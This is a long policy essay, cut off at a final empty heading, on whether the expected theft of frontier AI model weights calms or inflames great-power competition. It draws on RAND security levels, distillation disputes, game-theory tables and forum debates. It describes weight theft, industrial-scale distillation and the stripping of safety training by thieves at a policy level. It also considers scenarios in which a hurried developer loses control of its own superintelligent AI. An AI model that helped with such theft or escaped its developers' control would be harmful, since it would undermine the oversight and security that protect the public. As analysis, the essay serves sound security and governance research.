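# Whether Expected Theft of AI Model Weights Stabilizes or Destabilizes Great-Power Competition

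## Model weights, theft and the meanings of stability

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers produce them through training, an enormous computation over a vast amount of data. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable chips. The most capable models now matter to armies and intelligence services as well as to companies, so rival governments have a reason to want them. Many people in the American AI industry assume that a determined government will get them.

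Strategists disagree about how the expected theft of model weights affects great-power rivalry. Some think it calms the rivalry, because nobody needs to fear or attack a leader that keeps losing its lead in AI, whether that lead is measured in months or in capability. Others think it makes the rivalry worse, because a leader that expects to lose its lead has no time to be careful with it.

### What a copy gives a thief

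In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), the American policy research institute, explained why the weights are the part of a model worth stealing. Training a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day, takes thousands of processor-years of computing, a vast collection of text and many unpublished methods, and the weights are the product of all that spending. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, so the money that trained GPT-4 would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, which RAND thought harder to keep secret than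 the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting data centres, pointed out that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

Still, a thief who copies the weights gets only that version of the model. The thief can run it only as widely as its stock of chips allows, and does not get the training data, the engineers who know why the model turned out as it did, or the version that the leader will finish next. Much of the know-how needed to build that next version is not in the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A stolen model can make up for some of the shortfall, since the thief can use it to write code or generate training data for a successor. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models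 is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues for this reason that the likeliest targets are models that companies use internally and have not released. The value of a stolen model depends heavily on the theft lag, the time between the leader first having a model and the thief using it at scale.

### How well the laboratories guard their weights

RAND sorted defences into five security levels, each defined by the attacker that it should stop:

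- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers.
- SL2 can probably stop most professional attackers who act opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and the company's own disloyal employees.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, the kind that such an organisation can run more than a hundred times a year.
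- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Companies say little about where they stand on this scale. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* found one partial exception in Google's statement that it had aligned its Gemini 2.5 model with SL2. The most direct estimate for 2026 is in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay from that spring, which puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 and credits Anthropic with a few SL4 measures. A year earlier, Thiergart had guessed that most laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Both estimates are informal, but they are consistent with slow progress.

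Public commitments are lower. Google DeepMind's safety framework of 17 April 2026 sets a standard of "SL2+" for misuse risks, which according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* means SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Actual practice may exceed this minimum, but outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, is redacted partly to limit what attackers learn about the company's current protections. There is less doubt about SL5, the highest level. RAND judged it impossible in 2024, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that best practice at the frontier companies still does not reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is a written standard for that level whose first revision appeared only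 in May 2026.

If the SL3 estimate is right, the companies have built defences against criminals and insiders, but a major intelligence service that badly wanted their weights would probably succeed in stealing them. That judgment is not based on measurement, and the experts RAND interviewed agreed fairly well about the lower security levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the most capable states. It is therefore reasonable to expect theft, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is.

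### What is publicly known about theft

As of early October 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state copied the weights of a frontier model. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Nobody has shown that a foreign intelligence service was behind either leak. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model then in limited release, through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats this as the most serious of several lapses at Anthropic that spring. Access to use a model is different from theft of its weights, however, and the essay does not claim that the group took the weights.

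The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of never became public. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites interviews, published by Gladstone AI in 2025, in which employees of American developers reportedly said they believed that states regularly steal frontier weights. This account is third-hand, and Mahmood writes for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank that wants a tougher American response. It is poor evidence of what has been stolen, but good evidence of what people in the industry expect, which matters a great deal here.

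In January 2026, as Mahmood recounts, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI trade secrets in 2022 and 2023. Ding intended them for Chinese companies and China's national AI effort, and reportedly boasted of knowing Google's ten-thousand-chip computing platform, which "we just need to replicate and upgrade". That understates the work, because someone with stolen designs still has to build the machine and train the model. Stealing the weights provides a model that is already trained.

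Most of the public quarrel concerns a third practice, distillation, which means training one model on another model's outputs. Without access to the weights, the copier collects a very large number of the rival model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting imitation may be close in some areas and poor in others. Developers distil their own models all the time, and the White House accepted legitimate distillation even in its April 2026 memo accusing Chinese firms, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. It objected to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil US frontier AI systems", as quoted in TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation*.

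The scale does seem to be large. By Anthropic's own count, relayed by Mahmood, there were more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company traced these to at least three big Chinese developers and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to one of them, MiniMax. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three American agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) joined the accusation in September 2026. Later that month, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

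These practices are easy to confuse, and the literature doesn't always separate them. RAND's study of weight theft covers "mimicry" and lists distillation as an attack. An official who says that China is stealing American models may therefore mean imitation, for which there is a lot of evidence, while listeners may think the official means copied weights, for which there is no public proof.

### How far apart the two countries are

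Estimates of the American lead cluster around half a year. In April 2026 Mahmood put it at seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours in late 2026, found that the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier. The two estimates may well rest on overlapping data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, has spoken of a lead of six to nine months.

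All of these compare published scores, and there are two reasons to think they understate the American lead. The White House memo describes distilled models as matching American ones on "select benchmarks", which would make them look stronger in tests than in general use. American companies also hold unreleased models that no public test covers. Mahmood adds that Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, and takes this as a sign that Chinese companies depend on distillation, imitating each American release after it comes out. That is possible, but the steady gap isn't enough to show it, because two industries that improve at the same speed would also stay a constant distance apart.

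### Kinds of stability

People who study war use "stability" in more than one sense. One is crisis stability, which means that neither side would gain by striking first during a confrontation. Two states that each keep nuclear missiles on submarines have a good deal of it, because either could still retaliate after a surprise attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how stability can fail. Suppose a state values peace at 0, striking first at −40 and being the victim of a first strike at −100. If it thinks the other side is about to strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth −100*p*, so striking is better once *p* passes 0.4. If a new weapon makes a first strike more effective, raising its value to −10, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a suspicion the state could previously have tolerated becomes a reason to attack. In general, the more a state gains by striking first, the less likely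 an enemy attack has to seem before the state chooses to strike.

Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build up its arsenal faster in peacetime. The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union aimed at this by limiting missile defences, since a state has less need for extra missiles when its rival's defences are limited.

Attacks made out of fear also fall into two kinds, pre-emptive and preventive, which differ in timing. A state attacks pre-emptively when it thinks the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no bomb and no strike was imminent, but Israel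 feared that Iraq would have a bomb in some years. Poor crisis stability makes pre-emptive attacks more likely, while preventive attacks can happen without a crisis.

A single theft can improve arms-race stability while worsening crisis stability. Suppose the leading state alone has a model whose main military use is breaking into networks, and its rival is running a crash programme to catch up. If the rival steals the model and both governments know it, the crash programme becomes less urgent, so arms-race stability improves. But crisis stability worsens because, in a confrontation, each side must now worry that the other will disable its command systems first. The leader had no such worry before the theft, and now has a reason to move early.

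The result can reverse with a different model. If the stolen model is mainly good at finding and repairing flaws in its owner's software, the thief's networks become harder to knock out and the leader gains less by striking first, which improves crisis stability. But the leader has also lost its advantage and may spend heavily on the next model, which worsens arms-race stability. Whether theft stabilizes or destabilizes therefore depends on the kind of stability and on what the stolen model can do.

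### Expected, hidden and discovered theft

Both of those examples assumed that everyone knew about the theft, but often only the thief knows. Expected theft, by contrast, is a shared belief, before any theft occurs, that a rival will probably obtain the leader's weights. This belief can have effects even if it is false. A laggard that is confident of getting a copy has less reason to fear being left behind. A leader that shares the belief may decide that slowing down for safety would only waste months of a lead it will lose anyway, even if its security is perfect. Such expectations already guide priorities. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than twenty people from industry, government and research what mattered most in AI security, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first.

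If a theft stays hidden, the thief gains a capability while the leader still believes it is ahead. The leader may bargain, make threats or take its time over safety based on a lead it no longer has. The thief cannot openly use its new capability to deter anyone without revealing the theft.

Discovering a theft corrects the leader's mistake but also gives the leader a grievance. The distillation dispute is a milder example. Within six months in 2026, it led to a White House accusation, a joint warning by three agencies and a Chinese threat of countermeasures, even though it concerned only imitation. Discovering that a rival had copied a frontier model's weights would presumably provoke a stronger reaction.

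These differences limit what any piece of evidence can prove. Ding's conviction shows how a court handled a discovered theft of secrets, but it is weak evidence of how two governments behave when both assume that the leader's models will leak. The dispute is over whether a shared belief that a rival will steal the leader's weights makes great powers more or less likely to attack each other and to race recklessly.

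## The case that expected theft stabilizes

People who think expected theft calms great-power rivalry start from a simple idea: a state cannot run away with a lead that its rival keeps copying. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A determined state can steal the weights of a frontier model, and both rivals know it.
2. A leader's advantage therefore lasts no longer than the theft lag.
3. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for one state to dominate all others, nuclear powers included, needs a large lead.
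4. Theft keeps leads small, so winning the race is worth less and losing it is less dangerous.
5. Neither side then gains much by racing recklessly, or by attacking a leader before it gets too strong.

Supporters have mostly made this argument in pieces. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a preprint by two philosophers, gives the fullest academic version in one of its sections. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) It argues that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, but it does not claim that poorly secured laboratories make the world safer. That claim comes mainly from tentative posts and comments on internet forums. Some scholarship therefore supports the idea that theft shortens leads, but the further step, that shorter leads bring peace, rests mostly on informal argument.

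### Why a leader would keep losing its lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share the common view that AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would change this.

A leader might also decide that full protection requires too great a sacrifice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that closing every avenue of espionage could take years of extreme focus and would lose a country the foreign researchers its best companies now depend on. A government that believes this may prefer to tolerate some theft, and its rival can infer that preference.

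The argument depends on both sides expecting theft, and there is some sign that people who think about AI races do. In the role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Players' choices don't show what real intelligence services can do.

Suppose a leader's own research is twelve months ahead, but its rival can steal each new model and run it at scale three months later. The leader's effective lead is then three months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the model, and the thief's supply of chips also matters. They concede that AI may also help companies defend themselves, perhaps well enough to stop theft altogether. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, so the argument's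 premise that rivals can steal models could stop being true.

### How large a lead domination needs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it plausible that no single step in AI progress confers dominance, and that a state would have to be far ahead of its rival. Advocates of racing, by contrast, often imagine a threshold that lets the first country to cross it dominate everyone else, including a rival only one step behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their view with numbered capability levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate a country at level 15, but not one at level 29. On their view, theft makes dominance less likely because it keeps the rival close to the leader's level.

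Whether a theft lag is short enough to prevent domination depends on how fast AI is improving, because the capability gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed of progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader needs a 15-level gap to dominate and AI advances one level a month. A three-month lag leaves the thief only three levels behind, so the leader can't dominate. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research and progress rises to five levels a month, the same lag leaves the thief 15 levels behind, and the leader can dominate.

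Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise this problem, usually called an intelligence explosion. They reply that a leader who hurried through one would probably lose control of its own AI, and then no state would hold a decisive advantage. That may be a good reason for the leader not to hurry, but it is much less reassuring for the rival. The rival would face either a dominant enemy or an uncontrolled AI, and might want to stop the project in both cases.

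They also cite other research to argue that a lead may not turn into domination. Work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that AI advances are unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that pushing the frontier forward is getting harder relative to catching up. These points support the claim that domination needs a large lead, but they make theft less important to the argument. If leads rarely become decisive, rivals have less to fear even when the weights are perfectly secure.

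### What winning and losing are worth

Peter Jordan's forum post *Hot Take* makes the starkest case against security by comparing two extreme worlds. In a maximally insecure world, anyone can steal any model, so training one brings no profit or military advantage. AGI would arrive only if some rich group thought it would be good for everyone and paid for it as philanthropy. In a maximally secure world, nobody can steal anything, and the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the rest, so everyone has an enormous incentive to race. The real world lies between the two, and Jordan thinks each improvement in security moves it towards the second. He sets aside misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accepts that anyone worried mainly about misuse has a much stronger case for security.

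Another short post on the same forum describes the loser's position. If weights are easy to steal, a state that loses the race will not be without AGI for long, so losing is bearable. Securing the weights makes losing harder to bear. The writer calls this one plausible effect of better security and does not claim that it outweighs the benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point in a footnote that losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror" if AI gives the winner no decisive advantage.

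A RAND report on the race to AGI treats the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks. Expected theft lowers those benefits without changing the risks of haste. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how such a change could affect a government's choice, using a game in which two states each decide whether to race. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and only their order matters.

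| What happens | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates of racing think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Theft is only one of their reasons for lowering that payoff, along with sabotage and the difficulty of building a large lead.

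But a nervous government would still race under these numbers, because racing never leaves it worse off and earns it 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The payoff for holding back while the rival races, shown in the bottom row, stays at 0 throughout. That payoff should rise if expected theft makes losing bearable, and once it exceeds 1, a state does better by holding back even when its rival races. The stabilizing case therefore depends a good deal on how bearable theft makes losing, which is the part of the argument its supporters have developed least.

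An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a formal parallel, although it includes neither theft nor rival states. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research effort would stretch this to 69 months. If every laboratory instead published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without the rule, because no laboratory could get ahead of the others. Each would also take account of all the danger its research added, because its findings would advance every laboratory's AI together.

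Theft is a poor substitute for this kind of sharing. It takes time, and Gan notes that any delay in sharing restores part of the contest. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and by the same formula a three-month head start multiplies them by about 1.25. A short delay before theft would therefore reduce the reward for speed without eliminating it. Gan adds that private research gives laboratories a reason to speed up again, and a thief who copies one model gets only part of what the leader knows. Theft may also go mostly one way, so that the leader learns little from its rival.

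### Jordan's investment puzzle

Jordan noticed that his own reasoning seems to predict, wrongly, that investors would refuse to fund AGI. If several governments would immediately steal any AGI, the theft should wipe out most of the return on building it. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building AGI. Jordan said this confused him, and he was equally puzzled that anyone pays to develop models and then gives them away.

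The best reply is that investors and governments want different things from a model. In the informal essay *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a state such as Russia could not profit by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for an unreleased model that offers the best performance for its price. A thief would also have trouble selling to companies in countries whose courts enforce the developer's rights. Film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars making films that anyone can copy, and still make money because most of their customers pay.

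A head start of a few months can be valuable to a company, which can sign up customers and begin work on the next model before a stolen copy is running. Investors may also expect security to improve, or give theft little thought. They could therefore fund frontier training even if theft would deny a *state* any lasting advantage.

But this answer also weakens the stabilizing case. If companies can earn back the cost of training despite theft by foreign governments, the prospect of theft won't slow them much. A government that expects theft might decide not to start a crash programme for military dominance, while commercial competition could still advance the frontier at much the same speed. Expected theft would then not make racing pointless, though it could still remove a government's reason for pushing companies to go even faster.

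### Attacking a leader that cannot get away

The same reasoning applies to preventive attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first, a race raises the risk of war between great powers. Supporters of the stabilizing view accept that connection but deny that the advantage would last.

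An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a world in which the winner's monopoly on AGI would last almost forever and be fatal for the loser, so each side has reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. The essay calls this "preemption", by which it means releasing an AI early, not attacking anyone. If theft would end the monopoly within months, each side has less reason to take that risk.

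A state that can steal a rival's model has an alternative to bombing its data centres. Copying a model is cheaper than destroying a data centre and much less likely to start a war, so a government confident of getting a copy could let its rival's project continue. This is perhaps the most attractive argument in the stabilizing case, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not make it. They list theft, sabotage and military strikes as ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead, and don't consider whether a state able to steal would give up the other two. Such a state might steal the current model and sabotage the training of the next.

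Their later paper, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is more cautious about what theft achieves. It gives one sentence to the idea that espionage "could render any advantage ephemeral", citing the earlier preprint and an interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The next sentence warns that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. Knowing that no lead will last may calm a government in peacetime without reassuring it during a confrontation.

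Rendall and colleagues also doubt that preventive war is likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless research programme. If they are right, expected theft removes a danger that was already small. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But even a short delay before the theft could then leave the thief far behind, so the prospect of stealing the model would offer the least reassurance when it was most needed.

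### Spying as a check on rivals

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, defends weak security at AI labs on different grounds. In an informal exchange, he argued that races get worse when a state fears that its rival has a pivotal model and cannot find out whether it does. Theft lets the state find out. He guessed that the best outcome would be one in which major nations could obtain each other's models, and he thought that being able to check on rivals mattered more than theft's effect of making the prize for winning smaller.

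He compared the situation to counting nuclear weapons. Suppose two states are equally strong, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, each will spend more to guard against that chance. Each then responds to the other's spending, and they escalate although neither wanted to. Reliable information would let both stop. Habryka doubted that permission to use a rival's model over the internet would give a state the same assurance, because the state could not be sure that this was the rival's best model at full strength.

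*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of AI firms that agree to slow down, gives some support to the general idea. Each firm's progress is hidden for a time, and the longer that period lasts, the more tempting it is to break the agreement, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Spies who shorten that period should make the agreement easier to keep. However, the model is about firms delaying product releases, and a hidden theft may inform only the thief.

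Other participants in the exchange objected that stealing a model, unlike counting a rival's warheads, gives a state the weapon itself, which in this case it can use to speed up its own research. Habryka agreed that this was an important argument against letting models spread, and said he did not know whether protecting models from theft would, on balance, make a race better or worse. Gekker and colleagues, by contrast, expect theft to make the race worse because they think stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage.

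## The case that expected theft destabilizes

People who think expected theft makes great-power rivalry more dangerous mostly agree with their opponents that theft shortens leads. They disagree about how governments behave when the lead is short. Their argument has five steps:

1. If a rival steals a model that can do AI research, the leader's clear lead becomes a close contest.
2. A leader in a close contest cannot afford to spend months on caution.
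3. Neither side knows how far the other has got, so each fears that the other may finish first.
4. Governments respond to that fear with secrecy, military control and threats.
5. A leader that expects all this will start to hurry before any theft has happened.

Writers on AI policy have defended the first four steps at some length. They have said much less about the fifth, although it is the only step about *expected* theft. Most of their scenarios begin just after a rival has stolen something.

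### From a clear lead to a close contest

The best-known version of the argument is in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner feared that, just before an intelligence explosion, China would steal a model able to automate AI research. Even a country that had been far behind could immediately use its copy for AI research, and the American lead would vanish. He was not very worried about the theft of models of that time, and thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China.

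Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner that theft could wipe out much of an American lead, but they oppose the race he wanted America to win. They point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. An American superintelligence project might therefore help the rival programmes it was trying to beat.

Some writers claim more than the first step of the argument requires. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) warned that China might use espionage or sabotage to gain "a strategic monopoly on global power". But stealing a model only copies it, so theft alone would leave both countries with the model. To get a monopoly, China would also have to cripple the American project or make much faster use of its copy. Aschenbrenner thought the second was possible because China might build data centres faster than the United States and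 take fewer precautions.

### What a lead is for

A lead matters to safety because the leader can pause and still be ahead. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a country could "cash in" a healthy lead by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to do more work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The country could also use its AI to build defences against newly invented weapons, or give officials time to think. He compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of the first but is three times as long as the second.

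Competition can also lead a government to accept more danger. Rendall and colleagues observe that building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so the least careful competitor may win. They think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could reach that decision. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Theft could produce the same decision by raising the second number. If secure weights kept China's chance at 5%, the United States would do better to wait. If China stole a model and its chance rose to 20%, the United States would build, even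 though its own AI would be no safer than before.

The argument is stronger if the thief is reckless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who steal a model would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to deploy models safely. That seems right for criminals, but less so for a great power, which would be among the first victims if it lost control of its own AI. Aschenbrenner thought China might skip precautions, though he conceded that the Communist Party might instead see AI as a threat to its rule and stifle it with regulation.

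### tlevin's example

tlevin, a contributor to LessWrong, put numbers on the argument in the exchange in which Habryka defended weak security. Country X has an AI that can automate about 90% of AI research tasks. It needs two more steps to reach superintelligence, each taking four months at full speed. Country Y obtains the weights of X's current model, and X knows it. Because Y has only a fifth of X's computing power, it needs 20 months for each step.

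By those best guesses, X finishes in 8 months and Y in 40, so X has little to fear except that the guesses could be wrong. For each step, tlevin gives ranges that each country thinks are 80% likely to contain the true figure, and each country is less sure about its rival's progress than about its own.

| Months for one step | Best guess | X's range | Y's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's research | 4 | 2 to 8 | 1 to 16 |
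| Y's research with stolen weights | 20 | 5 to 80 | 10 to 40 |

X therefore worries that Y could reach superintelligence in as little as five months, while Y worries that X could do so in one month. tlevin thinks both sides would believe that Y could well win.

If Y had not obtained the weights, it would have needed about 18 months to match X's present model, with a range of 12 to 24. X could then count on at least 12 months while Y caught up and another 5 while Y went on to superintelligence. In tlevin's account, theft therefore cuts X's assured time from 17 months to 5. With 17 months, X could spend more than half its computing power on safety and negotiate with Y over how to verify promises and share the benefits.

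There is a mistake in this calculation. The five months are the low end of the range for *one* step, and Y has two to complete. If both steps turn out equally fast or equally slow, Y's fastest plausible time is 10 months. If the speed of one step reveals nothing about the other, Y is less likely to be lucky twice, and the figure rises to about 18 months. (That last number assumes a lognormal distribution, a common choice for estimates that may be too high or too low by some multiple.)

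| Months | tlevin's figures | Corrected, steps equally fast or slow | Corrected, steps independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's assured time without theft | 17 | 22 | 30 |
| X's assured time after theft | 5 | 10 | 18 |
| Left for caution without theft | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| Left for caution after theft | −3 | 2 | 10 |

The last two rows subtract the eight months that X needs at full speed. X loses 12 months to theft in every column, because Y no longer has to spend that time catching up, however long the later steps take. So the main conclusion holds, and theft still uses up most of X's safety margin in the middle column. But the correction gives X much less reason for fear. On tlevin's figures, X could lose even if it raced at full speed and its own work took exactly as long as it expected, while on the corrected figures it would still have a few months to spare.

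X might still lose if its own work went badly. If each step took X eight months, it would need 16 months, and a fast Y could finish in 10. Without the theft, Y would need at least 22 months, so X could be slow and still finish first. If the steps are independent, however, X's slow case is only about 14 months and Y's fast case is 18, so even this worry mostly disappears.

X has another reason to be calmer than tlevin suggests. The two countries start from the same model and face many of the same technical problems. If those problems turn out to be easy, Y will move quickly, but so will X, which has five times the computing power. Y can win only if something helps Y or holds back X in particular. Y might have more chips than X believes or find a shortcut that X misses, or X might slow down a great deal for safety.

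A frightened government may not reason this way, though. A participant in tlevin's thread argued that a state with several thousand nuclear warheads gains almost nothing from more, however many its rival has, but a state that obtains a powerful model and does not use it to build a better one may fall behind a rival that does. In this participant's view, the key factor is whether governments think such a gap might be decisive.

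tlevin also names conditions under which theft would be less of a concern. If AI is unlikely to escape human control, if the main danger is that its owners will use it to seize power, or if being slightly ahead brings no great military advantage, the world is probably better off with more AGI projects. And if it takes an enormous amount of computing power to get from automated research to a dangerous AI, a stolen model is less useful to a rival with few chips.

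### When strong security arrives

In tlevin's example, Y steals one model and then does both remaining steps itself. But a country that could steal the first model might be expected to steal the next two as well. If it did, X could never get far ahead, and the stabilizing argument would apply.

Another participant in tlevin's thread gave a reason why the theft might happen only once, and argued that the timing of very strong security at the laboratories is what matters. In this participant's scenario, a company builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, because the commercial rewards outweigh the prospect of theft. China steals the model immediately. Shortly afterwards the American government locks down the company, so China cannot steal its later models. But China now has its own automated researcher, and the United States races to build AI far beyond human ability in order to stay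 ahead. The participant argued that with earlier security, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position, and thought it would probably have waited longer before building such an AI.

The laboratory might have to stop work while it installs the new protections, which would slow the race. The participant doubted that this would happen, especially if AI was advancing quickly. The pause might also come too early, since it would be more useful once a developer has a transformative AI. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to face a choice under pressure. Strong security takes years to build, so a country that started late would have to either press on and let China have the result, or wait and risk its lead.

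Habryka rejected the premise that strong security would arrive. He thought protecting weights from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement, and he did not expect it.

Whether the fifth step is right depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. If both governments expect theft to continue indefinitely, the leader gains little by hurrying, except perhaps during an intelligence explosion. If both expect theft now and strong security soon, they have much more reason to hurry. The rival wants to steal the best model it can while it still can, and the leader wants to reach the powerful models once strong security is in place, when it can keep them. Strong security would also end the kind of spying that Habryka thought might reassure rivals, just as both governments were speeding up.

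### Secrecy, military control and threats

Proposals for stopping theft suggest how governments might respond to it. Arnold, a political scientist, compares the leading laboratories to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require safety tests, disclosure and some state-enforced secrecy for the middle tier. He would put the most dangerous models under near-military control, with government-audited data centres, security-cleared staff, and state secrecy for both the models and the methods for building them. Aschenbrenner expected the American government to impose a harsh security crackdown eventually, perhaps only on the brink of superintelligence. He cited a security expert who thought that even a crash programme by the companies would probably fail if stealing the weights were China's top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10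 per cent would more or less require a government project.

Measures like these can make a rival more suspicious even when their purpose is defensive. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a laboratory has become more secretive to protect its models or to hide accelerated development. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competition between great powers draws the state further into AI development while mistrust prevents credible verification. The paper illustrates the danger with AI 2027, a forecasting scenario in which the leak of a model called Agent-2 to a foreign power sets off a rush to copy and scale it. The scenario shows how its writers expect governments to behave, but it is not evidence that they would behave that way.

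The record since 2024 only weakly supports the fourth step. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, found that commercial deals and looser export controls had departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach judged the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner could reply that the crackdown is still to come. But the American industry already widely expects theft, and so far that expectation has not been enough to put its laboratories under military control.

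Katzke and Futerman argue that very tight security, besides its cost in money and talent, would probably concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could destroy in a single attack. They also see a dilemma, because America's rivals can keep pace if espionage works but may use force to stop the project if it fails. This supports the view that expected theft is stabilizing, since securing the project could provoke an attack.

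They don't find the insecure project reassuring either. A rival might not attack if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race, but that would require a dangerously close race with no safety margin left. On their account, theft may reduce the danger of war while increasing the danger that somebody builds an AI they cannot control. Even the reduction is uncertain, since the leader might attack to stop the thief from using its copy.

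### Winning the race or slowing it down

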